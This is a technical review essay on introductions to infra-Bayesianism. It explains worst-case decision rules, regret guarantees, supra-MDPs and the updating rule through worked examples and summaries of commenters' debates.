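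The answer changes what Matolcsi's guarantee permits. If the coin is secret, someone who knew that every fourth digit was 0 could get that quarter of the digits right for certain and half of the rest on average, or 62.5%. An agent that guessed 1 throughout the square-free sequence would get only 61%. Its regret would stay above zero however long it ran, so a good learner could not behave that way. Matolcsi's claim that it could is therefore true only if Murphy can respond to the random guesses, a condition the story omits.

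The translation also carries over at least one theorem. Under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy pointed out that a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues about learning in zero-sum games also gives a regret bound for decision processes whose transitions return sets of distributions. A proof that an agent can learn to play well against any opponent is therefore also a result about infra-Bayesian learning.

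Wentworth's version leaves out three parts of the theory, one of which is updating. The solution to a game is a complete plan made at the start, so an agent that follows it never needs to revise a belief. An agent that wants to start again partway through has to know what to carry forward. In a short account of the theory in the comments, Demski gives this as a large part of the reason for having infradistributions.

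Learning guarantees are also missing. The table gives a best plan for one digit, but it doesn't show that after many digits the agent will do nearly as well as if it had known from the start which game it was in. Matolcsi's essay supplies this guarantee, which is its main addition to Wentworth's sketch.

The last omission is the general infradistribution. It still fits a zero-sum game, but Murphy's moves are stranger than choosing an environment, and a reader would be unlikely to guess them from a story about a deity who picks the worst world. For example, given two of the a-measures from the exercise sheet, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25), Murphy chooses between paying a bet in full and paying half of it plus 0.25.

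It is uncertain how much a newcomer loses by this. In the discussion of the advertisement, Kosoy wrote that it wasn't clear which infradistributions the theory needs. Physicalism seemed to work better with a type other than credal sets, while early results on learning pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets. Kosoy also doubted that a good update rule was as necessary as Demski had suggested, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more.

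### What readers made of Murphy

Some readers remembered Murphy's malevolence better than the laws he must obey. One commenter under Matolcsi's essay assumed that infra-Bayesianism is "maximally paranoid" and asked whether ordinary Bayesians wouldn't do better when nobody is out to get them. Matolcsi replied that Kosoy would say full Bayesianism isn't really an option, since nobody has hypotheses that describe the whole world, but he agreed that infra-Bayesianism is unnecessarily paranoid. The commenter was right that caution can lead to worse results, as a slot-machine experiment by Aryal and colleagues later showed for mostly safe worlds. But "maximally" is wrong, because the agent stops guarding against anything it has learned that Murphy can't do.

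The same misunderstanding appeared under a companion post published the same day. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi (2023) argued in lay terms that the principle, under which an agent never treats any event as bad, is not specific to physicalism. Suppose an agent thinks extra copies of the same suffering add less and less harm, and assumes the worst about every place it hasn't looked, including the insides of quarks. It then assumes that those places already contain huge numbers of copies of any suffering it might cause.

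If harm grows with the square root of the number of copies, the first copy counts for 1 and the millionth for about 0.0005. An agent offered a child's ice cream in exchange for torturing someone would accept, because it assumes that quarks are already full of torture but can't assume that they are full of ice cream too. Matolcsi saw this as a serious flaw in the theory. Kosoy answered that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be happening somewhere, as physicalism assumes. An agent with a law that rules out torture inside quarks would refuse the offer.

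One reader concluded that an agent which assumes the worst would be willing to do horrible things, because the results would still be better than it expected. Someone replied that the agent soon notices that the chair in the room isn't broken, infers a law that protects the chair, and has no reason to break it.

A more careful objection concerned situations that are already worse than chance. If a student has answered every question wrong on a five-choice test, replacing the answers with random ones would raise the score to about 20%, but an agent that assumes the worst would expect the new answers to be wrong as well. This is true of an agent whose only hypothesis is complete ignorance. But if the agent gives even 10% weight to the law that the replacement is fair, replacing the answers is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and leaving them alone is worth 0, so it replaces them. The ignorant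 hypothesis adds 0 to both options and so doesn't affect the choice, as in the meteor example.

The reading group also asked whether anyone could Dutch-book an infra-Bayesian agent. Matolcsi was fairly sure that nobody could, because the agent plans ahead and can refuse both sides of a bet. A slightly tighter version of the argument is that a plan that loses money in every possible case has a negative worst case under every hypothesis, so its weighted value is negative too, and an agent that can get 0 by declining every bet will do that instead. The argument works only if the agent judges whole plans and then sticks to them.

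### Has the theory produced anything?

Wentworth had asked for the theory's major results, and Matolcsi replied in the essay that there weren't many. Matolcsi knew of no strong guarantees for general environments and wrote that infra-Bayesian physicalism had produced no actual results. Kosoy called the claim about physicalism unfair, since the original article on it contains theorems, though no major ones.

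Matolcsi then distinguished internal results, which are about a theory's own concepts, from external ones, which answer questions people had asked before the theory existed. Mathematicians have proved many beautiful theorems about complex functions, but the subject became so widely studied because it also answered external questions, such as how prime numbers are distributed. Matolcsi counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the rest of infra-Bayesianism as internal, and worried that outsiders imagined there were more external results. For example, a group of young researchers had written to ask whether it was yet feasible to combine several competing scientific theories in one infra-Bayesian model.

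Kosoy replied that the distinction depends on the original question. If the aim is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, a regret bound for a simple slot machine is a step towards it, and a strong enough bound would itself be evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence. This reply adequately defends the research programme, but it doesn't help newcomers decide whether to spend months on the mathematics. Matolcsi's warning is more useful to them.

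The warning is now out of date in one respect. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the most general known theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian agents, though with bounds that are not quite as tight. This is still an internal result in Matolcsi's terms.

The reading group asked whether any sufficiently smart agent would be infra-Bayesian, though the essay doesn't discuss whether real AI systems would be. Matolcsi reported that Kosoy guessed yes. Matolcsi thought that real agents would at best approximate the theory, as with Bayesianism, and could easily imagine that the first AI systems to threaten the world would not be very coherent. Infra-Bayesian laws need less detail than full descriptions of the world, but Matolcsi suspected that a useful law would still need more detail than any agent could manage. Matolcsi guessed that, for understanding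 how an AI will think, little would prove useful beyond the basic Bayesian insight that agents update on evidence.

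## Do introductions state the worst-case rule and its guarantees correctly?

In the formula for the decision rule in Larsen's distillation, each policy has its own worst world. But Larsen describes the rule in words as choosing the action with the highest expected utility "in the world with the least expected utility", which sounds as if the agent first identifies a single worst world and then chooses the best action for it. This is the first place where the distillation encourages the most common misreading of infra-Bayesianism, that the agent acts as if it lived in the worst possible world.

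Preparing for the worst world can lead to a different choice than following the worst-case rule. Suppose a traveller must pack either a coat or a light jacket, and has Knightian uncertainty about whether the destination will be snowy or hot. The coat is worth 0.4 in snow and 0.1 in heat. The jacket is worth 0.3 in snow and 0.9 in heat. Snow is the worse world because the better choice there is worth only 0.4, compared with 0.9 in heat, so a traveller preparing for the worst world would pack the coat. Under the worst-case rule, the traveller would pack the jacket, because its lowest value is 0.3 and the coat's is 0.1.

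A bigger problem is that Larsen introduces the set of environments without a prior over hypotheses. A reader asked where the set comes from, because an agent whose set contained every possible environment would "do some crazy things". Larsen answered that in Newcomb's problem the set contains just one environment per policy. In the same reply, Larsen wrote first that the agent has a set of possible worlds instead of a distribution over them, and then that it has a collection of hypotheses, each with a probability. The second description is correct, but it appears only in the comments, and Larsen followed it with a guess that the set contains almost all probability distributions, which could easily leave a reader more worried than before.

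### When the worst hypothesis matters

The correct rule averages the worst case under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's probability. Under this rule, the agent in the meteor example from the comments on the original introduction gave "anything could happen" a probability of only 0.05, so it played the slot machine instead of saying goodbye to its family.

The possibility of a meteor did count slightly in favour of saying goodbye, which keeps its value of 0.1 even if the meteor comes. If the meteor's probability had been above 6/7 (about 86%), it would have changed the agent's choice. The meteor hypothesis would have no effect on the choice if the meteor made saying goodbye worthless too, or if it were a "meteor of bliss" that made everything wonderful whatever the agent did.

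A precaution that slightly lowers the normal payoff can still be worth taking. Suppose the agent can phone its parents before playing, which lowers its payoff by 0.002 in normal conditions but yields 0.1 if the meteor comes. Phoning and then playing is worth 0.95 × 0.698 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.6681, slightly more than the 0.665 for playing straight away. The agent therefore makes the call and then plays the slot machine, so the possibility of a meteor does not paralyse it.

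If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with probability 0.05 can change the difference in value between two policies by at most 0.05. Without such a limit, an unlikely hypothesis can dominate the comparison. For example, a possible loss of 1,000 under that hypothesis lowers a policy's value by 50, so the scale of the utilities matters as much as the prior.

Another commenter objected that the worst case for anyone is a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody plans their life around that. Kosoy replied that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and that the agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. Kosoy summarized the theory as assuming the worst "only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable".

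"Unknowable" here has to mean unknowable to this agent. If none of its hypotheses limits the risk of a stroke, the agent will never learn the limit, however much medical evidence it sees. The commenter also correctly pointed out that if some possibilities lie outside all the hypotheses, the agent hasn't found the true worst case either. The hypothesis "anything could happen" is always true, but it guarantees almost nothing, so the agent needs a more informative hypothesis that is also true.

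Kosoy answered that this is still a weaker requirement than the Bayesian's dogmatic belief in a simple world. An infra-Bayesian has to assume only that the universe has some exploitable properties that are simple and easy to compute.

### From one environment to a law

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* avoids Larsen's problem by defining everything for a single environment first. The second part, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, uses the example of a bird that can step on one of three levers, which release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Each step has a loss of 0 if the bird gets seeds and 1 if it doesn't.

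Because the bird may live indefinitely, later losses count for less. If L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses at successive steps, the total loss is

(1 − γ)(L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …)

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. Always stepping on the best lever has an expected loss of 0.1, and always stepping on the worst has an expected loss of 0.7. The regret of always using the worst lever is the difference, 0.6.

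A bird that doesn't know the probabilities has to spend time learning them. The first 100 steps make up 9.5% of the total when γ is 0.999, but only 0.1% when γ is 0.99999, so exploring early has almost no effect on a patient bird's total. Gelb calls a class of environments learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret in every environment of the class goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

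Some classes of environments are not learnable. In an example that Gelb takes from Marcus Hutter, there are two environments. In the first, going left on the first move leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. The second swaps the two outcomes. An agent that goes left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them, however patient it is. A state that causes such a permanent loss is called a trap.

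The third part replaces environments with crisp causal laws. ("Crisp" means that the law uses credal sets, not general infradistributions.) Start with a set of environments and choose a policy. Each environment then gives a probability distribution over destinies, which are infinite sequences of actions and observations. The law assigns to the policy the smallest credal set that contains all these distributions. Every later definition has a counterpart in the earlier post:

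| | With environments | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of a policy | its average loss in the environment | its highest average loss over the credal set |
| Best policy | lowest expected loss | lowest worst-case expected loss (minimax) |
| Regret | expected loss minus that of the best policy | the same, with worst-case expected losses |
| Regret under a prior | average regret over environments (Bayesian regret) | average regret over laws (infra-regret) |
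| Learnable class | regret can go to 0 in every environment | regret can go to 0 under every law |

Gelb's bird example doesn't include a law, but one is easy to add. Suppose the first lever releases seeds with a probability from 0.4 to 0.9 that may change at each step, while the other levers work as before. The worst-case expected losses of the three levers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, so the best policy is to use the second lever. Always using the first has a regret of 0.1.

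Suppose the bird also considers another law, under which the first lever releases seeds with probability at least 0.85 and the other two levers behave as in the earlier law. The first lever's worst-case loss under this new law is 0.15. If the bird gives the new law probability 0.3 and the earlier law 0.7, then always using the second lever has an infra-regret of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and always using the first has an infra-regret of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.07. A patient bird can do better than either by using the first lever for as long as its average loss there stays below 0.5. Murphy would gain nothing by letting the lever do well for a while and then making it fail, because the bird would leave once its average loss reached 0.5.

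Gelb shows that a policy with the lowest possible infra-regret always exists. If a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law a positive probability, a family of such policies also learns the class. An agent that minimizes its average regret therefore doesn't need separate instructions to learn.

Gelb justifies minimax partly by saying that other decision rules can be reduced to it, which is true of some rules. In the original urn, where the probability of red is between 0 and 0.25, a less cautious agent might average the worst case with the value at the midpoint, 0.125. It would value a bet on black at 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.8125. An agent using the worst-case rule with the narrower range from 0.0625 to 0.1875 would agree with it on the value of every bet. So a designer can adjust how cautious the agent is by changing the set. But no set can make the worst-case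 rule reproduce a rule that always goes by the best case.

The third part also contains a mistake about the space of policies. Gelb describes a deterministic policy as a partial function that specifies actions only for histories the policy could itself produce. He then treats the set of these policies as a subset of the complete tables, which specify an action for every history. A reader objected to this. The set of policies is instead a quotient of the set of complete tables, because tables that differ only on unreachable histories count as the same policy.

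With two actions, one possible observation and two steps, there are eight tables. Each table specifies an action for the first step and, for each action the agent could have taken there, an action for the second step. The agent can reach only one of the two second-step actions, so there are only four policies. The correction doesn't affect the result that a best policy exists, because the proof needs the policy space to be compact, and a quotient of a compact space is compact.

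### What low regret guarantees

Suppose the true environment obeys one of the agent's laws. Its distribution over destinies then belongs to the law's credal set, so the agent's actual expected loss cannot exceed its worst-case loss under the law. By the definition of regret, that worst-case loss equals the best achievable worst-case loss plus the agent's regret. Therefore

actual expected loss ≤ best worst-case loss under the law + regret under the law.

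Under its original law, the bird is guaranteed an expected loss of at most 0.5 plus its regret. It can still do much worse than the best possible in the real world. If the first lever always releases seeds with probability 0.9, a bird that stays on the second lever loses 0.4 more per step than it needs to, even though its regret under the law is 0.

The bird gets a stronger guarantee if it also considers the law "at least 0.85". That law is also true, so a bird with low regret under both laws must have an expected loss of at most about 0.15. The inequality holds for every true law in the agent's class, and the most informative one gives the tightest limit. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against a player who knew the true world, which is a stricter standard than infra-regret. Their agent could therefore do worse than a well-informed Bayesian without contradicting any theorem.

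Gelb's sequence explains the guarantee better than the other introductions do, but states it most plainly only in the fourth part. Gelb says there that a policy's loss bound under a less detailed model also holds in the full environment, as long as the environment is consistent with that model. The third part defines regret but leaves readers to work out what it means in practice.

### Why put probabilities on laws?

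A reader of the third part found the definition of infra-regret strange. It has three layers of uncertainty: probabilities for the laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and probabilities within each member of a credal set. The reader understood the two inner layers but asked why an agent should treat the choice of law as random and then assume the worst about everything the law leaves open.

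Kosoy gave four answers. First, average and worst-case regret are both standard in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the new definitions are their direct counterparts. Second, the average is optional, and Kosoy's own papers prove bounds that hold uniformly for every law in a class. Third, an agent could also have Knightian uncertainty about the weights. Fourth, the average measures how well a policy learns, because it compares the policy with one that already knows which law is true.

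Suppose a policy has a regret of 0.1 under one law and 0.3 under another. If the two laws have equal weight, the average regret is 0.2. If the agent knows nothing about the weights, the worst case is 0.3, which is the ordinary worst-case regret. If it knows only that the second law's weight is between 0.2 and 0.6, the worst case is a weight of 0.6, which gives an average regret of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22.

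The reader then asked what could justify giving probabilities to laws, since laws are for cases where the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy replied that the class of laws probably contains a less detailed version of the truth. One could start with a prior that favours simple but intractable hypotheses, replace each hypothesis with a tractable law that leaves out some of its detail, and keep the probabilities.

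Kosoy also offered a more practical reading, in which the weights determine how much regret the designer will tolerate under each law. An infra-regret of 0.001 keeps regret low under any law with a large weight. Under a law with weight 1/1,000, it only limits regret to 1, which is no constraint because losses never exceed 1. Complicated laws take longer to learn, so it makes sense to give them lower weights. This defence is more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to believe that a law is true with probability 1/100.

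### Tigers and ranges of probabilities

In the fourth part, Gelb shows how to build a law by leaving out detail. The example is a conservation group that must decide each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers. If the group protects them, the probability that the tigers die out by the next year is 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability depends on how well the tigers' territories connect, which is hard to measure. The group's best estimates of this probability are 0.2 when 25% of the territories connect and 0.08 when 50% do.

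A Markov decision process describes such a problem by a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A full model would have a separate state for each level of connection. Gelb merges these states into one called "extant", so the probability of extinction when the group does nothing becomes a range, from 0.08 to 0.2. A decision process with such ranges is a supra-MDP. The true probability may vary within the range from year to year, and may depend on the whole history.

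Gelb gives no costs, so suppose that each year without tigers has a loss of 1, protection costs 0.1, and two years remain. Protection has no benefit in the last year. In the first year, protecting the tigers gives a total loss of 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16, and doing nothing gives a worst-case loss of 0.2, so the group protects them. If it had used the midpoint of the range, 0.14, instead of the worst case, it would have done nothing.

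Working backwards from the final year finds the best plan for any finite number of years, but Gelb's formula for this method leaves out the current year's loss. Suppose protection costs 0.15. The total loss is then 0.21 with protection and 0.2 without it, so the group should do nothing. Gelb's formula omits the 0.15 and compares 0.06 with 0.2, so it would recommend protection however much it cost.

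Gelb makes a similar mistake when describing the process as a game against Murphy. Gelb has Murphy maximize the agent's loss at the next step, but the worst case for the total loss may require Murphy to cause less loss now so as to cause more later. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and the definition of a supra-MDP doesn't depend on them.

For an infinite sequence of years with discounting, Gelb proves that some best policy depends only on the current state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is a supra-POMDP. Supra-POMDPs are exactly as general as crisp causal laws. A crisp causal law can be turned into a supra-POMDP whose hidden state consists of the environment Murphy has picked and the history so far.

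### Can an agent with low regret still behave foolishly?

In February 2023, Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism and a technical post on what the theory guarantees in environments that none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes. Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees improve on the classical ones but are weak, because an agent can have low regret under all its hypotheses and still do something pointless forever.

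In one of Matolcsi's examples, an agent sees a 0 or a 1 on each turn and cannot influence which. Seeing a 1 gives it a loss of 10. Each turn it also chooses between action X, which adds no loss, and action Y, which adds a loss of 1, so it should obviously always choose X. Suppose it instead chooses Y for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X for good when the pattern breaks. Its hypotheses are infra-bandits, laws under which the possible probabilities of each observation depend only on the current action.

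This policy has low regret under every such law. If a law prevents Murphy from making a 1 nearly certain, the alternating pattern is very unlikely to last. If a law lets Murphy show a 1 every time, Murphy can make the agent lose 10 per turn. The alternating pattern would make it lose only 5 + 1 = 6 per turn, so Murphy has no reason to exploit the flaw. But if the real world alternates, the agent loses an extra 1 on every turn of its life.

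Adding the law "every other observation is 0" would rule this policy out. Murphy could then make a sensible agent lose at most 5 per turn but could make this one lose 6, so its regret would be 1. Other patterns need more detailed laws. About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so if the agent has the same flaw on the square-free sequence, it loses about 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per turn there.

Under the law "every fourth digit is 0", Murphy can make the agent lose 7.5 per turn by showing a 1 everywhere else, so the flaw remains harmless and the policy keeps its low regret. Under the law "every fourth and every ninth digit is 0", Murphy can make the agent lose at most 6.67 per turn by showing 1s. Exploiting the flaw now makes the agent lose more than that, and its regret is about 0.41 per turn. An agent with low regret under this more detailed law therefore cannot have the flaw.

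Matolcsi illustrated this with a story about an agent that has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand. The agent then finds a coin in its pocket on a sunny day, and none of its laws explains why Murphy would allow so much good luck. The theory then no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the stove. Matolcsi admitted that the story was somewhat unfair, because a law that explained most of the good luck would restore the guarantee.

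An obvious repair is a law that everything unrelated to the stove causes at most some average loss, but Matolcsi found no satisfactory way to define the average. A law about every 100 turns fails in an environment where runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. An average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on γ, which is incompatible with the definition of learnability. If γ is 0.999, for example, the agent's life is effectively about 1,000 turns long. Under a law that depended on γ, the stove could start turning things to gold after 500 burns, and that number could grow in proportion to the agent's life. The agent would then always need half its life to test the law.

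Kosoy agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't keep the agent away from the stove, but thought that a natural learning algorithm would. Such an algorithm occasionally picks a hypothesis that is still plausible and follows the best policy for it. The agent would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the foolish policies, and found a simple case that shows the difficulty. Observation p adds a loss of 0 and observation q adds a loss of 1. Action a adds 0 and action b adds 0.1. The agent's only hypothesis is that anything can happen. One optimal policy is always to take a. Another is to take b after seeing p and a otherwise. Murphy can show q every time, so both policies have a worst-case loss of 1 and a regret of 0. But if p appears every time, the second policy incurs an unnecessary loss of 0.1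 each time.

Banning the second policy could be a mistake, since taking b might cause p to appear. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never rule out some hidden benefit. Matolcsi accepted that the problem might be unavoidable, but still found it odd that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee. Kosoy's defence makes foolish behaviour look unlikely for sensible algorithms, but Matolcsi's examples still show that low regret does not rule it out.

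Matolcsi also reported a result that weakens one of the usual arguments for the theory. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction learns that every even bit is 0, whatever the odd bits are. This supports the listener to Kosoy's interview who had thought so. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody knew whether the result still holds if each even bit has only an 80% chance of being 0. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a law for either pattern, so it doesn't need a difficult theorem about a predictor that no computer can run.

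### Which guarantees have been proved?

In the discussion below Matolcsi's review, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm. An agent can meet it crudely by trying whole policies one after another, but Kosoy thought this missed the point, which is to exploit regularities in the world.

Matolcsi's technical post contains a simple proof that every class of infra-bandits is learnable. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others less and less often. For each action, the law limits how high Murphy can push the long-run average loss. The agent switches if the action it currently prefers starts to do worse than the best action's limit. Matolcsi also reports a more general theorem of Kosoy's about supra-POMDPs with finitely many states. A class of these is learnable if the agent can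 get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does, which excludes traps.

Learnability says only that regret eventually goes to 0. A regret bound says how fast. The best-known bounds are for supra-MDPs that return to their starting state after every H steps. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and E the number of these episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on total regret are as follows:

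| Result | Bound on total regret | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 2020 | H² × (S × A × E²)^(1/3) | yes |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | H × (S³ × A × E)^(1/2) | none known when Gelb wrote |

Under the older bound, the average regret per episode falls with the cube root of the number of episodes, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many episodes. Under the newer bound, it falls with the square root, so 100 times as many are enough.

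The newer bound grows faster with the number of states. In a problem with 100 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, where the loss is at most 1 per step, regret cannot exceed 10 per episode, so a bound is informative only when it falls below that. If we ignore hidden constants and logarithms, the older bound becomes informative after about 200,000 episodes and the newer one after about 2 million. The newer bound becomes the better of the two only after about 200 million episodes. Gelb calls the newer bound an improvement, which is right for long runs but not for every problem.

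Appel and Kosoy obtained it as a special case of the general theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). That theory builds on Dylan Foster and colleagues' "decision-estimation coefficient", which roughly measures how much performance a learner must give up to tell its hypotheses apart.

Appel and Kosoy compare their approach with two other ways to handle cases where no model is exactly true. One assumes that some model is approximately right, but this usually requires the approximation to be good in every state, and realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. The other lets an adversary change the environment between episodes, but learning then often requires an impractical amount of data. Even in the manageable cases, the environment must have a simple, unambiguous description within each episode, whereas a credal set can leave parts of the environment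 unspecified within an episode too.

Kosoy has also proved regret bounds for bandits whose arms have credal sets. For supra-POMDPs, Kosoy wrote under the 2023 review that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good bound, though one very likely existed. None of these results shows how an agent should handle traps, which cause losses it can't make up in later episodes, as when a bird dies on its first visit to a lever.

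## How do introductions explain updating on evidence?

Regret guarantees apply to whole policies, evaluated from the start, but an agent can rarely work out in advance how it would respond to every possible observation. It usually has to make an observation, update its beliefs and then decide. If its belief is a set of distributions, the usual rule of conditioning each one separately can make it abandon its own best plan.

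### A coin and two possible worlds

Diffractor and Vanessa demonstrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and after tails it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

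| On heads, says | On tails, says | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to always say "tails", which guarantees 0.5. If the coin lands heads, conditioning each environment on that result leaves the agent as uncertain as before, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer sees a reason to keep to its plan, even though switching lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.25.

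The agent has left out what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. It would have said "tails", so that half of the game contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These are the values of b in the agent's two a-measures, and the measure m in each has a total of 0.5, the probability of heads. The agent's options are now worth:

- "heads": 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25.
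- "tails": 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5.

These are the values in the first two rows of the table, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

Diffractor and Vanessa also consider an agent that would have mistakenly said "heads" if the coin had landed tails. Its off-history value is 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When the coin lands heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so this agent should say "heads". Two agents that consider the same two environments and both see heads should therefore give opposite answers, because they would have acted differently on tails.

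The timing of Murphy's choice makes this less strange. In the table, Murphy picks one environment for the whole game. An agent that conditions each environment separately acts as if Murphy could pick again after the coin has landed. If Murphy really could, always saying "tails" and naming the side that came up would each be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the agent would be right to be indifferent between them. So separate conditioning suits a world that can change after each observation, and goes wrong when the world is unknown but fixed.

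### Why listen to the earlier self?

A reader of the original introduction didn't see why the agent's earlier self should be right and its later self wrong. The reader changed the example so that saying "heads" after the coin lands heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Always saying "tails" is still the best policy. It guarantees 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1 and saying "tails" might earn 0, so the reader asked whether "heads" is then the better choice.

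The reply from the theory's side was that one can also ask a Bayesian why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective. An update rule answers the narrower question of how an agent should revise its beliefs if its earlier self could make its later selves act as it wished. This is the right question for a learning agent, because regret compares policies as they look from the start. The reply included an exception for cases where the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own.

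I think the reply is good enough for anyone designing an agent. In the reader's version, an agent that expects to condition separately knows beforehand that it will end up with a guarantee of 0.3. It would sacrifice up to 0.2 to have someone restrict its later choices, which an agent with the better update rule doesn't need.

The same reader asked why the worst case is taken over environments and not outcomes. In the original example, each of the four policies can end with a reward of 0, so a rule based only on the worst outcome would rank them equally. More generally, an agent following this rule would devote all its efforts to avoiding the worst outcomes, however unlikely.

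Another reader doubted that an agent with limited resources needs to be perfectly consistent over time, since humans aren't. The reply was that there is little point in weakening a requirement the theory already meets, though a practical algorithm might well use something simpler. For instance, an agent that forgets everything except the current state might do only slightly worse in decision processes where it can get from any state to any other.

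### The rule, and an urn with three colours

The coin example doesn't show the whole rule, because both environments predicted heads equally well. One reader, thinking of a train whose position is measured with some error, asked whether updating meant revising several bell curves separately, and whether anybody had a worked example. Someone replied that updating is not the same as revising every distribution, and that updating a credal set usually produces something that is no longer a credal set, but gave no example.

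Kosoy and Appel's rule needs a function g, which gives the payoff the agent would have received in each outcome that the observation has ruled out. It has four steps:

1. Cut down each measure m to the part that fits the observation.
2. Add to its b the expected payoff, according to g, from the part that was there before the cut and is now gone.
3. Subtract the lowest b in the set from every b, so that a bet that always pays 0 is worth 0.
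4. Divide every m and b by the number that makes a bet that always pays 1 worth 1. This number is the normaliser.

Write E for the worst-case expected value before the update. The new value of a bet f is then

[E(f if it fits, g if not) − E(0 if it fits, g if not)] ÷ [E(1 if it fits, g if not) − E(0 if it fits, g if not)]

where "it" is the outcome, and the second bracket is the normaliser. With a single distribution, the terms containing g cancel and Bayes' rule is left, which is why a Bayesian never has to think about g.

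In the coin example, the agent that would have said "tails" on tails has b = 0.5 for COPY and b = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. It subtracts 0.25 from both, then divides by the normaliser, 0.5. Both measures end up with a total of 1, with b = 0.5 for COPY and b = 0 for REVERSE HEADS. The agent started with an ordinary credal set, but after one observation it no longer has one, because b for COPY is 0.5 rather than 0.

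An invented example shows the other half of the rule, which applies when the distributions assign different probabilities to the evidence. An urn holds red, black and green balls in proportions of either 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. Someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't green. The agent may bet on red or on black, and a correct bet pays 1.

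Whether the agent should pick red or black depends on whether it was holding a ticket that would have paid 1 on green. If it was, g is 1; otherwise, g is 0.

| | No ticket (g = 0) | Ticket (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First urn after steps 1 and 2 | red 0.6, black 0.2, b = 0 | red 0.6, black 0.2, b = 0.2 |
| Second urn after steps 1 and 2 | red 0.1, black 0.2, b = 0 | red 0.1, black 0.2, b = 0.7 |
| Subtract | 0 | 0.2 |
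| Normaliser | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Value of a bet on red | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value of a bet on black | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The agent without a ticket bets on black and the agent with one bets on red, although the announcement has already made the ticket worthless. The ticket worked as insurance against the second urn, where red is rare. Most of the balls in that urn are green, so an agent with a ticket was already going to do well there and can concentrate on doing well if the urn is the first. An agent without a ticket still has to guard against the second urn. Even a small ticket changes the bet, which switches from black to red once the ticket pays more than 0.2.

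Conditioning each urn separately would give red a probability of 3/4 or 1/3 and black a probability of 1/4 or 2/3. A bet on red would then have the better worst case, 1/3 against 1/4, whether or not the agent has the ticket. That is the right bet for the agent with the ticket, but the other agent would switch from a plan that guaranteed 0.2 from the start to one that guaranteed 0.1.

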